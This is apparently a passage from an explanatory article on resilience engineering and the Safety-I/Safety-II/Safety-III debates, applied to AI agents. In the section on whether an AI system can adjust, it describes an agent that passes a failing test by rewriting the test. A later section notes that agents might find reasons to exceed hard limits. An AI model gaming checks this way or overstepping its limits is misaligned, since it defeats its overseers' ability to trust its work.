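# Resilience engineering and Safety-II in systems that depend on AI

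## Where resilience engineering came from and what it studies

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people and organizations keep risky systems working when events go beyond what the designers planned for. Its researchers began with nuclear control rooms, cockpits and hospitals, and have since moved into software companies, shipping and disaster response. Accident investigators usually start from a failure and work back to its causes, but resilience engineers are more interested in why most dangerous work ends well even though the plans for it routinely turn out wrong.

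Resilience engineers study *sociotechnical systems*, meaning people, machines, rules and organizations that together produce a result none of them produces alone. On a hospital ward at night, for example, two nurses look after the patients, a doctor is on call elsewhere, pumps deliver drugs at set rates, monitors sound alarms, and a staffing rule determines how many nurses work the shift. Whether a patient gets the right dose depends on all of these. If the drug cabinet is empty, the pharmacy is closed and no procedure covers the case, a nurse might phone a friend on another floor and borrow a vial. An engineer who examined only the pumps, or a manager who examined only the rule book, would not learn that the ward depended on that phone call.

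### From Three Mile Island to the 2006 volume

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had what was then the worst accident in American commercial nuclear power. A National Academies panel reviewing research needs for the US nuclear regulator and the industry called it a "fundamental surprise". A fundamental surprise shows people that their understanding of the world was wrong, whereas a situational surprise, such as a pump failure, is something they already knew could happen. The panel concluded that research on human performance had to cover the whole sociotechnical system around the reactor, not just the controls and displays.

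Woods and Hollnagel's *Anomaly Response* says the accident led to international efforts to re-examine how teams of operators handle emergencies and to replace analog control centers with digital ones. Cognitive systems engineering began with those studies of control rooms. Its practitioners treat operators and their machines as a single unit that perceives, decides and acts. Le Coze's *The 'new view' of human error* (2022) traces the school to Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods in the 1980s and 1990s.

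Much of their criticism in those years concerned the phrase "human error". Woods and three co-authors examined it in a book-length report, *Behind Human Error* (1994). In *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure*, Woods and Cook (1999) extended the argument from power stations and transport to medicine. They wrote that investigators usually stop once they have found a human error, and so learn nothing further. Richard Cook, a physician, had already observed in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that built-in safety components block most sequences of events that could end in an accident, and that practitioners block most of the rest. Investigators who blame practitioners for the rare accident therefore miss the accidents that the same people prevented.

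The name "resilience engineering" dates from the next series of disasters. Ohio State University's profile *Woods, David* dates his development of the field to 2000–2003, as part of the response to several accidents at NASA. One was the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, and Woods advised the investigation. Fourteen senior researchers met in Söderköping, Sweden, in October 2004, and the book that followed, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), edited by Hollnagel, Woods and the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, became the field's founding text. In its *Prologue*, Woods and Hollnagel complained that hindsight dominates safety work. After an accident, a company naturally works hard to prevent the same accident, but this prepares it poorly for a different one.

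### The envelope and its edge

Two of the field's central terms are *competence envelope* and *brittleness*. The competence envelope is the range of situations a system can handle with its existing plans, procedures and automation. Every envelope has limits because resources are finite and the world keeps changing. Brittleness is a sudden collapse of performance when events push a system past those limits. A brittle system may appear to work very well until it reaches them. Woods adds in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* that the limits move, that nobody knows exactly where they are, and that the people in charge tend to overestimate how much the system can handle.

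*Adaptive capacity* is the potential to change how work is done when events change, and it has to be present before anyone needs it. After a bus crash, for example, emergency room staff can cope with more patients than usual, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they need extra people, more floor space and quick access to scanners and laboratories, all of which other departments control. Whether help arrives in time depends on arrangements and habits that were in place before the crash. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) also uses the example of space shuttle mission control, whose teams constantly rehearsed anomalies while expecting that the next real one would match nothing they had rehearsed.

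A crew can follow the plan all day and still be adapting in Woods's sense, provided its members keep checking whether the plan fits the situation and could change course if it didn't. Adaptive capacity is hard to observe in advance because it shows only under stress, and a skeptic can fairly ask whether "the system had adaptive capacity" means anything more than "the system survived". The concept is useful only if researchers can identify particular resources, such as slack, authority or working relationships, before a crisis comes.

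Brittle systems break down in several ways. Sometimes they run out of ways to respond while the problem is still growing, which Woods calls decompensation. Sometimes each department does its own job well but makes the next department's job impossible. And sometimes an organization keeps using an approach that has stopped working. Woods gives the example of the space shuttle Columbia. People at NASA, under pressure to keep to schedule, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits.

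Woods argues that tuning a system for the disturbances its designers expect makes it more fragile to unexpected ones, drawing on a mathematical result by the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle. Average performance improves, but a larger share of the failures are very large. He says such collapses aren't more common because people keep catching trouble early, so smoothly that their managers hardly notice. When a surprise does get through, managers tend to conclude that somebody broke the rules. They demand stricter compliance, and staff lose some of the initiative that had been preventing collapses.

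### Four meanings of resilience

In a 2015 paper, Woods distinguished four of the ideas that people call "resilience." Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, summarize that paper in their review of the field's first twenty years. Eisenberg applies the four concepts to a power grid in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*.

*Rebound* is the return to a previous state after a disruption, as when repair crews restore a power grid's lines after a storm. *Robustness* is the ability to withstand stresses that the designers foresaw. A utility can make the grid more robust by replacing wooden poles with composite ones that survive the storm. The two can conflict, since composite poles cost more and are harder to replace once they break.

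*Graceful extensibility* is a system's ability to keep performing when a surprise pushes it beyond the conditions it was prepared to handle. Eisenberg's example is a backup generator, which carries a site through a blackout but is poorly suited to long-term use. The example is doubtful because whoever bought the generator had planned for blackouts. A better one would be a blackout that outlasts the fuel, in which operators work out an unplanned way to share power with neighboring utilities and large customers.

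*Sustained adaptability* is the ability to keep adapting over years as demand, weather, suppliers and technology change. Eisenberg points to microgrids, small local networks that can serve new functions. Microgrids are better seen as a product of sustained adaptability, which lies in the utility's ability to keep redesigning its grid, including parts it has already redesigned.

Woods holds that resilience engineering should study graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability, and that treating robustness as resilience is misleading. Engineers already had the term "robustness" and good methods for achieving it. Studying rebound alone can't explain how well a system recovers, because recovery also depends on what was in place before the disruption. For example, how fast crews restore power after a storm depends on what the utility had in place beforehand.

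His boundary isn't the only one in the field. In *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2009), Hollnagel defined a resilient system as one that can adjust how it functions before, during or after changes and disturbances, and so keep performing as required. That definition can include all four meanings. *Robustness and Extensibility in Infrastructure Systems* (2017), a draft by Eisenberg and twelve co-authors including Woods, also gives robustness a larger role. It argues that robust systems fail when their procedures become outdated or a surprise overwhelms them, while extensible systems fail when coordination breaks down or resources run out. It therefore treats resilience as the ability to use both strategies and switch between them. That seems right, because a utility that had to improvise through every ordinary storm would have no capacity left for an unusual one.

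### Reliability and redundancy are something else

Reliability and resilience are easy to confuse, partly because both words suggest that a system keeps working. Baxter's *Resilience Engineering*, a university handbook entry, distinguishes resilience as dependability that persists when a system faces changes. Woods, in Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), called reliability "a record from the past". A computer service that has had an hour of downtime in three years is reliable, and that record is a good guide to next year if next year resembles the last three.

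Woods uses the example of Houston, where Hurricane Harvey brought the third "one-in-500-year" flood in three years. If the floods were independent and the label correct, the odds of three such floods in three years would be one in 125 million. It is far more likely that the estimate was wrong or that the world had changed since someone made it. Woods considers what he calls model surprise more important than a bad estimate of frequency. In a model surprise, an event reveals a mismatch between the world and the way the system's builders understood it, which no count of past events would have exposed.

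Surfing Complexity's *Traditional versus resilience engineering views* (2026), a post on a blog about software reliability, compares where engineers put their effort under each view. On the traditional view, they look for a root cause, assign action items and try to prevent repeats. On the resilience view, they study how several factors interacted, build expertise and try to get better at handling incidents nobody has seen before. Most organizations need some of each. On a ward with unreliable pumps, for example, nurses would use up their ingenuity on pump failures and have little left for unfamiliar problems.

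Redundancy means keeping spare copies of a component so that one can fail without stopping the system. Its value depends on the copies failing independently. If each of two power supplies fails independently on one day in a thousand, both will be down on one day in a million. If a flood also disables both on one day in ten thousand, they will fail together about a hundred times as often.

According to Woods's 2025 lecture slides, *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Rayo and colleagues re-analyzed eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. They found, among other things, that complex cockpit automation can hide connections between systems, so that backups designed to be separate behave like a single point of failure.

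Even when redundancy works, it supplies more of a response that the designers had already chosen. Adaptive capacity lets people find a different response, often by putting spare resources to a new use. The vial that the night nurse borrowed was somebody's spare stock, and it helped only because she knew whom to call.

### Five founders and their disagreements

A few people shaped the field, and they took it in different directions. Herrera and colleagues describe Hollnagel as the builder of models and methods, Woods as the formal theorist, Dekker as the political voice and Cook as the storyteller. Surfing Complexity's *On the writing styles of some resilience engineering researchers* (2020) likewise calls Hollnagel "the framework builder". His best-known framework is Safety-II, which proposes understanding safety by studying everyday work that goes well. Another framework lists four potentials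 that a resilient organization needs: to anticipate, monitor, respond and learn. Hollnagel has acknowledged that he based the list on practical reasoning rather than data.

Woods studies events that test a system's limits more than he studies ordinary success, and he has tried to derive general laws from those events in his theory of graceful extensibility. Sidney Dekker mainly criticizes bureaucracy. In the approach he calls Safety Differently, he argues that accumulated rules and paperwork stop competent people from adapting. He has also warned fellow advocates about their enthusiasm, because managers who praise flexibility may end up holding front-line workers responsible for safety.

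Leveson broke most sharply with the field. Fourteen years after co-editing its founding volume, she wrote in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's picture of conventional safety work bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done in at least seventy years. If she is right, part of the field's claim to novelty rests on a caricature. Its observations about brittleness would still hold, because they concern how systems behave at their limits, not what safety engineers do.

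Herrera and colleagues, who work in the field themselves, also point out that resilience engineers rely heavily on a handful of prominent authors and seldom criticize one another in print. Resilience engineers recommend looking ahead, yet most of their studies are case studies made after the event. A good case study can show in detail how a team dealt successfully with a problem, but it is much weaker evidence that teams with the same habits generally do better than teams without them.

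### The question that AI raises

Woods wrote in 2018 that catching trouble that plans don't cover is "a fundamentally human capability", however much technology helps. Organizations are now giving AI systems work that people used to do, which raises the questions of whether automation takes away the human ability to adapt, on which these systems have relied, and whether AI could supply that ability instead. Woods's cases show that people do this work, but they can't settle the second question because they come from emergency medicine, spaceflight and the running of large websites at a time when people were the only part of the system able to improvise.

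By December 2025, Woods was describing the way companies deploy AI as "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice" in his slides. He argues that people are delegating more authority to more capable software, which makes the consequences worse when the software misbehaves, while developers overestimate its competence and underestimate how often the real world produces exceptions. He also cites the failure at Amazon's cloud service on October 20, 2025, and outages at Microsoft's Azure and at Cloudflare within about a month, as signs of how far one breakdown now spreads.

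Woods used the word "malpractice" in a lecture, and the evidence on his slides is narrower than that charge. The most detailed study there concerns cockpit automation, and the cloud outages illustrate tangled infrastructure more than faulty AI. Woods wants engineers to design AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting through software tools or machines) as "collaborative players" that can still coordinate with people and with one another when something disrupts the work. He does not ask companies to stop building them.

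## Safety-I and Safety-II: preventing failure or supporting success

Safety-I and Safety-II are Erik Hollnagel's names for two ways of defining safety. Safety-I means that as few things as possible go wrong, and people pursue it by finding and removing the causes of failure. Safety-II means that as much as possible goes right, which people pursue by supporting the adjustments workers make every day. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for hospitals, sets out both definitions and argues that safety managers rely far too heavily on Safety-I.

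Suppose a patient receives ten times the intended dose of a drug. A Safety-I investigator looks for what failed, perhaps a confusing label or a tired nurse, and removes the cause or adds a barrier such as a second signature. A Safety-II investigator starts by asking how nurses on that ward get the dose right on other nights, with the same labels and staff shortage.

According to the hospital paper, the Safety-I outlook took shape in industry between about 1965 and 1985, when plants were simple enough for people to follow what went on inside them. Hospitals adopted it later. They had been trying to reduce harm since the Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human* in 2000, and the paper calls their progress "glacially slow". The paper grew out of EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, which was written for air traffic control and appeared in 2013, just after the safest year then on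 record for aviation.

Applying one diagnosis to both air traffic management and hospitals seems a little odd. Air traffic managers had so few accidents left that they had good reason to study something else. Hospitals have plenty of failures to learn from, since up to 10 percent of inpatients come to harm, according to the white paper. In hospitals, the complaint has to be that learning from failure hasn't worked, which is harder to show.

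### The argument, with objections

Hollnagel begins with the claim that nobody can fully specify work in advance. In what he calls an intractable system, people know only part of how the system works, and it changes before anyone can finish describing it. Some clinical guidelines for common complaints such as headache or asthma run to fifty pages or more, and some public health systems have over 2,000 policies technically in force. A doctor who read and followed all of these would have almost no time left for patients.

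Leveson replies that engineers don't need a full description of the work to prevent a particular accident. If a valve left open after maintenance could cause a disaster, an engineer can redesign the plant so that an open valve does no harm, without studying everything else the maintenance crew does. The claim also holds more strongly for some systems than for others. Hollnagel and his co-authors list aviation, mining and manufacturing among the well-engineered systems that need only small adjustments, which is a large concession because the idea's first white paper was about aviation.

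Like Cook, Hollnagel and his co-authors see the staff as the reason the system works at all. They argue that people adapt when the situation differs from the plan, by making do when time, materials or information run short and by avoiding conditions they know cause trouble.

Leveson accepts that people adjust, but says they can do so only with the information and controls that designers have given them. She describes flights on which the autopilot compensated for a failing engine so well that the pilots learned of the problem only when it could no longer compensate, too late for them to diagnose the failure. At Fukushima, the tsunami flooded the basement that housed the electrical supply the operators needed. She argues that operators can be resilient if they can tell in time that a hazard exists, have accurate information about the system's state, and have some action available that would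 help. Designers determine these conditions long before the emergency, so a study of the operators alone leaves out much of the explanation.

Safety-II's most distinctive claim is that the same adjustments produce both success and failure. A nurse who skips a double check because her colleague is busy may have kept the ward running that way on hundreds of nights. When a patient is harmed, Hollnagel and his co-authors expect to find an unlucky combination of ordinary habits more often than a single broken part. Some of the conditions behind it, such as a nurse's headache or a quarrel between two departments, may have disappeared by the time anyone investigates.

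If success and failure share their causes, knowing how the work usually succeeds can't by itself explain why it failed on a particular occasion. The investigator has to study the failure closely and compare it with occasions when the work succeeded. Leveson adds that operators often can't tell whether a habit is safe until it causes an accident, because the other conditions for an accident may not have occurred together yet.

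The white paper goes too far when it concludes from this claim that "safety cannot be managed by imposing constraints on normal work". Airlines, for example, require pilots to lock the cockpit door, which keeps attackers out but takes away some flexibility. The rule also had terrible consequences on the Germanwings flight whose pilot used the locked door to carry out his suicide. Leveson mentions that case but still thinks the rule is right, because attacks from the cabin are more likely.

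### One failure in 10,000

The argument concludes that counting failures does not show what produces safety. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, an organization that investigates only its failures never looks at the 9,999 successes. With this approach, a safety manager whose ward goes a year without failures has nothing to study and no proof that last year's spending did any good.

The arithmetic is weaker support for counting successes than it seems. A hospital that gives a million doses of medicine a year at that failure rate has 100 failures and 999,900 successes. If the staff halve the failures, anyone would notice the drop to 50, while the successes rise to 999,950, an increase of 0.005 percent. Hollnagel and his co-authors say that measuring safety by what goes right makes it easier to demonstrate improvement. But if each dose either goes right or goes wrong, the number of successes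 is just the total minus the failures, and it shows the same improvement much less clearly.

The 999,900 doses still hold information about how nurses actually work, which neither count captures. Safety-II requires people to watch the work and ask about it, because relabeling the same statistics adds no information.

Some of those successes are also due to luck. In 2026, Leveson restated her case for hospitals, using the example of a patient who receives an inappropriate drug but isn't harmed. Someone who classifies doses by outcome would count this one as a success. Leveson classifies them by *hazard*, a system state that can lead to a loss, so she counts the wrong drug as a hazard whether or not it harms the patient.

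She also objects that Hollnagel never properly defines "goes right". A chemical plant that meets its daily quota while polluting the neighborhood does something right and something wrong, and it could easily do more of both. The white paper loosely defines the term as everyday clinical work that "achieves its stated purposes". That helps only if those purposes include safety, in which case the manager must again list the harms to avoid.

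### Leveson's alternative

Leveson argues that Safety-I is a caricature of what engineers do. By her account, they ask stakeholders which losses they won't accept, then work out which hazards could lead to those losses. Ideally they eliminate a hazard. If they can't, they make it rarer, and failing that they limit the damage. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a patient's feeding tube to the wrong line. A manufacturer could eliminate that hazard by making connectors that don't fit each other, whereas a hospital policy on checking tubes would only make the mistake less common. All this happens before anyone gets hurt, so "reactive", Hollnagel's word for Safety-I, describes it poorly.

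She allows that Hollnagel's picture comes closest to the truth in workplace safety, which she says split off from the rest of safety engineering a century ago. More importantly, she says that standard practice today is to explain accidents as linear chains of failures and look for a root cause, which is roughly how Hollnagel describes Safety-I. So her evidence suggests that he is wrong about when safety engineers act but largely right about how they think accidents happen.

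Nancy Leveson's own approach, Safety-III, treats accidents as the result of inadequate control over hazards rather than a chain of failures. It covers managers, regulators and software as well as operators. One of her main examples is an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a heavy storm. The crew tried to slow down with reverse thrust, but the designers had programmed the software to block it in flight, and the software's conditions for recognizing a landing hadn't been met. The plane ran into a mound at the end of the runway. No component had failed, since the software did what its designers had specified.

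Both schools can use this accident to support their view. Leveson treats it as a design error that better hazard analysis might have caught. Someone from Hollnagel's side could say that the pilots recognized the situation and tried to adjust, but ran into a constraint added for safety. Both accounts are true, but they lead to different repairs. The first suggests improving the software's test for having landed. The second suggests giving the crew a way to override it, though that would bring back the danger the block was meant to prevent.

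Each camp criticizes the other's theories more harshly than they deserve. Hollnagel and his co-authors list Leveson's accident model, STAMP, among those that reason backward from effects to causes. Leveson suspects that Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which maps how everyday variations combine, is actually linear. *Safety III; more of a prequel than a sequel*, a Danish commentary from patientsikkerhed.dk, points out that Leveson draws on models from the Second World War. She would probably not object, since she insists that most of Safety-III is decades old.

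*safe by design* (Surfing Complexity, 2020) sums up the remaining disagreement well. Leveson thinks a system that depends on people adapting is dangerous because its designers haven't finished their job, while resilience engineers think designers can never finish it. The blogger finds both positions persuasive. They are closer than they sound, since Leveson herself writes that engineers now build systems too complex to test exhaustively and that nobody can design in unlimited resilience. She therefore concludes that people should think harder about whether to build some very dangerous systems at all, and how much autonomy to give them.

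### The evidence and the risk perspective

In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) asked whether workplaces are made safer by Safety-II and two related movements, Dekker's Safety Differently and Human and Organizational Performance, which is popular in American industry. He reported that no peer-reviewed study had shown that these ideas reduced incidents or injuries, though regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand had already taken them up. He also complained that Hollnagel keeps changing his definitions. By 2020 Hollnagel had announced a next step, "Synesis", which merges safety with quality and production in one management system.

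Cooper called his article a position paper and wrote it to start an argument. It shows that the advocates promoted their ideas before the evidence supported them, but not that the ideas are false. The charge is still serious, because the advocates want companies to change how they protect people. Some of his other points are weaker. He says the movements have no practical methods of their own, but he also describes FRAM, which Hollnagel developed for this purpose. Cooper could reasonably answer that FRAM only helps an analyst describe work, and that a description doesn't prevent an injury. He finds that all the schools he compares, including conventional safety, regard people as part of the solution. If so, the contrast that gives Safety-II its appeal is partly a matter of emphasis.

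Terje Aven, a risk researcher from outside both camps, holds that combining risk science with safety science gives a fuller understanding of Safety-I, Safety-II and Safety-III than safety science alone, according to a summary of his paper on AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. Risk analysts ask how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Hollnagel's definitions include neither. They refer only to the number of events, with the phrases "as few things as possible" and "as many things as possible", so read literally, they count a bruise and a death each as one thing gone wrong.

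### Are they complements?

Defenders of Safety-II usually say it was never meant to replace Safety-I. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite call the two views complementary and say that most adverse events are simple enough to handle in familiar ways. They want managers to keep their existing methods, add some study of everyday work, and stay alert to the possibility of failure. Their journal article *Resilient health care* uses stronger language, saying that health care needs to "switch the focus" to enabling things to go right.

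This exasperated Leveson because, in her reading, Hollnagel spends 200 pages of his 2014 book attacking established practices and then recommends continuing them. She also quotes his 2018 book, where he says that efforts to ensure that everything goes well should *replace* efforts to prevent things from going wrong. That statement is hard to reconcile with the white paper.

The modest claim that Safety-I and Safety-II complement each other is the one worth defending. A hospital can investigate its medication errors and also spend an afternoon a month watching how nurses prepare drugs, and each activity will probably improve the other. The nurses may explain why people ignore a certain warning label, and the error reports may suggest which part of the routine to watch. The two views stop complementing each other when a manager has to decide whether to forbid something. For example, a rule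 that requires two signatures for a dangerous drug must either apply to a nurse who is alone on the ward at night or exempt her. Advice to combine both approaches doesn't help the manager write that rule. The manager needs to know how bad the possible harm is and whether anyone could undo it.

### Can an AI system adjust?

Hollnagel and his co-authors wrote that a technical component is *bimodal*, meaning it either functions or fails, whereas people perform sometimes better and sometimes worse but never fail completely. In their view, technology can run by itself only where its surroundings are completely specified and nothing varies unexpectedly. Elsewhere, people have to handle whatever was not specified or expected.

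Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and AI agents, don't fit on the technology side of that line. A model asked to summarize a patient's record might produce an excellent summary, one with a small omission, or one that includes an allergy the patient doesn't have. In the last case, there is no broken part for an engineer to replace. By the white paper's test, the model's performance varies the way human performance does.

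Variation isn't the same as adjustment, however. A model can answer the same question differently even when nothing in the situation has changed, because the software picks its words partly at random. The nurse who borrows a vial is responding to an empty drug cabinet. If an AI agent finds a database offline and fetches the same figures from a backup, it seems fair to call that an adjustment, because the agent has responded to a change in conditions in a way that keeps the work going. An engineer can test for the difference by running the agent many times under identical conditions, where any variation is noise, and then taking the database offline.

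The model may have no access to the reasons for its own behavior, but this probably doesn't matter for the definition. Hollnagel and his co-authors say that people take their everyday adjustments for granted and stop noticing them, so they can hardly require a worker to understand each one. It matters a good deal to everyone else on the ward, though. Colleagues can ask the nurse the next morning why she borrowed the vial, and her answer will usually be good enough to act on, but an agent can give an equally fluent explanation that has little to do with what caused its behavior. Safety-II investigators rely mainly on asking people how they get the work done, so they lose much of their method when software does the work.

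The claim that success and failure come from the same source applies fairly well to AI. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to make a failing software test pass. When one approach is blocked, the agent tries another. This is usually how it finds the bug, but sometimes the other approach is to rewrite the test. Training the agent never to look for another approach would make it useless. It would be better to remove its permission to edit tests, a constraint of the kind Leveson recommends, because the agent could still make useful adjustments.

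Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's systems approach to machine learning in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model sorts cases.) They argue that benchmark scores, robustness and even alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want) are properties of a component. Good components are necessary, but an accident can happen even when every component meets its specification.

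One of their examples is a model that American health care organizations used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used each patient's past medical costs as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Black patients had spent much less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias and still missed it. Studying the model's successes would not have helped much, because the model could predict costs accurately for many individual patients while the program as a whole sent care to the wrong people. To find the bias, someone had to specify the harm first and then look for it.

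Kroll and his co-authors don't fully fit either view, though. They say that safety takes continual effort and is never solved, as resilience engineers have said for twenty years. They also criticize AI developers who leave users to catch errors, a useful warning to anyone who takes Safety-II to mean that the staff will cope. Yet they describe humans in passing as "often the most hazardous components" of a system. Hollnagel could cite the phrase as evidence that the attitude he attacks persists even in a paper that relies on Leveson.

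### Rare disasters and frequent surprises

The white paper advises managers to choose which events to study by how often they happen, not by how severe they are. Small, frequent events are easier to understand and change, and their costs add up. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (Eisenberg and Alderson, 2026) is about measuring vulnerability, not Safety-II, but one of its examples shows where that advice goes wrong.

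They imagine a community power grid with a 10 percent chance of a moderate blackout, which leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unmet, and a 1 percent chance of a severe one, which leaves 1,000 unmet. The expected loss is 0.10 × 15 + 0.01 × 1,000, or 11.5 megawatt-hours. The utility can afford to eliminate only one kind of blackout. If it eliminates the moderate kind, the chance of any blackout falls from 11 percent to 1 percent, but the expected loss only falls to 10 megawatt-hours. If it eliminates the severe kind, the chance of any blackout only falls to 10 percent, but the expected loss falls to 1.5 megawatt-hours.

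A manager who goes by frequency would fix the moderate blackouts and leave most of the expected loss in place. Going by frequency isn't always wrong, because the better choice depends on the size of the severe blackout. If the severe blackout lost 100 megawatt-hours instead of 1,000, fixing the moderate kind would leave an expected loss of 1.0 and fixing the severe kind would leave 1.5, so fixing the moderate kind would be the better choice by both frequency and expected loss.

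Watching normal work doesn't reveal much about rare failures. Someone who observes 500 doses on a ward where one in 10,000 goes wrong has about a 5 percent chance of seeing a failure. Expected loss is a useful guide only for people who will still be there to average their losses over many years, so it is a poor guide when a single event would kill patients or destroy a company's only records.

Prevention should come first where the harm would be severe and irreversible, even if it is very unlikely. An agent that can delete a hospital's records or change the rate of a drug pump needs hard limits that hold even when it finds what looks like a good reason to exceed them. Designers should leave more room for adjustment where surprises are frequent and mistakes are easy to repair. If a clinic changes its hours, for example, the receptionist can fix any mistakes a scheduling agent makes, and trying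 to foresee every such case would waste a lot of the designer's effort.

Designers can move many tasks from one group to the other. Leveson cites the undo button, and an older proposal by Jens Rasmussen that designers should make errors immediately visible and reversible. If a hospital keeps deleted records for thirty days, staff can reverse a mistaken deletion in that time, so the hospital can let both its staff and its software work more freely. In Leveson's similar example of electronic prescribing, when a doctor appears to order a lethal dose, the system can prompt the doctor to confirm it. The doctor can then correct a typing error or go ahead with an unusual treatment.

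The hardest case is a rare, irreversible harm that nobody has thought of. Engineers can't design out the hazard because they haven't identified it, and if the event is over before people notice it, they have no chance to adjust. The organization can still control how much damage the system is able to do when it decides how much authority to give it.

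## Work as imagined and work as done when procedures are built into AI

*Work-as-imagined* is work as designers and managers believe it happens, and *work-as-done* is work as it actually happens. A hospital's procedure for getting drugs from the pharmacy is work-as-imagined, while a nurse borrowing a vial from another floor is work-as-done. Hollnagel (2017) points out in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?* that people imagine their own work too. Someone who plans their day in the morning can correct the plan at noon, but a manager who plans other people's work months ahead and in another building may never find out that the plan needed correcting.

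Like managers, AI developers mostly have information about work as imagined. They have to describe the work to a system or give it data to learn from.

### From the prescribed task to the taboo

French-speaking ergonomists distinguished work as imagined from work as done long before resilience engineering had a name. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces the distinction to a research center where psychologists selected adults for training courses. Two of its researchers, the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge, found that the aptitude tests did not correspond to real work. In *L'analyse du travail* (1955), they told analysts to study both what a task requires and how workers meet those requirements. They also noticed that workers have to find their own cues that the requirements are changing. For example, a machine operator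 might listen for a change in pitch that isn't mentioned in any manual.

Trinquet (2012), in *Qu'est-ce que le travail?*, credits Catherine Teiger and Jacques Duraffourg with finding in the 1970s that there was always a gap between the work planners prescribed and the work people performed. Ergonomists in this tradition call these the prescribed task and the real activity.

In *Mind the gap* (2021), the psychologist Steven Shorrock also distinguishes *work-as-prescribed*, which is set out in rules and procedures, from *work-as-disclosed*, which is what people say or write about the work. Some procedures are defunct because nobody follows them, although they remain in force. Some practices are taboo, so the people who do them don't disclose them, and managers usually don't imagine them either. One of his examples of taboo is the preparation of intravenous injections. *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*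 (Shorrock, 2020) explains that disclosure can fall short because people don't know enough about the work, find its technical details hard to explain, or fear what will happen if they speak up.

A developer who wants to automate a ward's drug round will probably read the manual for the prescribed version of the work and interview the head nurse for the disclosed version. Even if the developer does both carefully, they may not know how staff prepare an injection at four in the morning.

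### Why the gap is normal

Hollnagel argues that anyone who imagines how work will be done also has to imagine the conditions in which it will take place. Makers of computer chips and pharmaceuticals spend a great deal to keep their working conditions close to the imagined ones, but most other industries can't do this.

Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015), in *Where the rubber meets the road*, cite a study in which only 24 percent of intensive-care patients received all the care that guidelines recommended. They also describe a guideline for testing whether a patient can breathe without a ventilator. Staff must first reduce the patient's sedation, which is the previous shift's job. If that shift was too busy to do it, the next one can't follow the guideline, even if its nurses are willing.

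In this case the gap is useful, because the nurse who postpones the test protects the patient. A nurse who skips the second check on an intravenous drug also departs from the written procedure, but may harm someone. An auditor who compares the ward's work with its manual will record both as deviations, but can't tell which one was dangerous without knowing what each step is meant to prevent.

Like Hollnagel, Dekker (2025) regards human variability as an asset. In *The ironies of human factors*, he says that few of the usual remedies, including procedures and automation, would work without it. This doesn't imply that people usually adapt procedures well to the case at hand.

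### When software carries out the procedure

The nurse at the ventilator can see that the patient is still deeply asleep. A program set to start the breathing test at eight o'clock will start it anyway unless its designer thought of this possibility, a sensor or record captures it, and a rule specifies what to do next.

Software also repeats a procedure's flaws at every site that uses it. Suppose forty hospitals adopt a guideline with one step that can't work. When people carry out the guideline, each ward finds its own way around the step, and some of these workarounds are bad. If the hospitals use the same software to carry it out instead, they all make the same mistake at the same time. This uniformity is an advantage only if the failure produces a visible symptom, in which case forty identical failures are easier to notice than forty quiet workarounds, and one correction fixes them all.

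Agents built on language models are more flexible than the program that starts at eight. If someone has noted "still sedated" in the record, an agent may well work out that the test should wait. But it can only use information that reaches it, and much of what makes a rule unsuitable on a given night is never typed in.

Software also makes it harder to depart from work-as-imagined. Shorrock observes in *Learning from all operations* (2022) that work-as-imagined becomes part of the environment in which people work. A nurse can ignore a laminated sheet on the wall, but she can't get past a screen that requires her to fill in a field.

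### Three ways in

Imagined work can enter an AI system through developers' written instructions. A guideline that Clay-Williams and colleagues examined in an Australian intensive care unit shows how written instructions can go wrong. The unit had often canceled planned operations at short notice for lack of beds, and the surgeons had stopped trusting it. The new guideline defined three states. At green, the unit could consider extra surgical patients; at amber, it was nearly full; at red, it canceled planned surgery. The guideline had no step for telling the surgeons when beds were free, although it looked ready to use.

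A person following that plan would probably phone someone about spare beds at green. An agent that treated the plan as a complete list of duties would cancel operations at red but tell nobody about the spare beds at green. Those beds would stay empty without triggering an error message, and the agent's record would show full compliance.

Work as imagined can also enter a model through training data taken from official records. Hospital staff write these records partly for insurers, regulators and lawyers. The chart for the night of the borrowed vial shows a dose given on time, so a model trained on such charts would learn that the drug supply had worked. Recorded diagnoses may also be less certain than they appear. Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can cause organ failure, has no universally accepted definition, and experts who review the same cases often disagree about which patients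 have it. A developer who trains a model to predict sepsis has to choose a definition, which the model then applies to every patient.

Developers also build work as imagined into the tasks they use for testing. A typical test gives the system a clear request, all the necessary documents and no interruptions. In an office, the request may be ambiguous and the key document may be in the inbox of someone on leave. Ombredane and Faverge found the same problem in the human aptitude tests they examined seventy years ago. A high score is evidence that a system can do the task as tested, but it predicts less about performance in an office when more of the job consists of work the test leaves out, such as finding documents.

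### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

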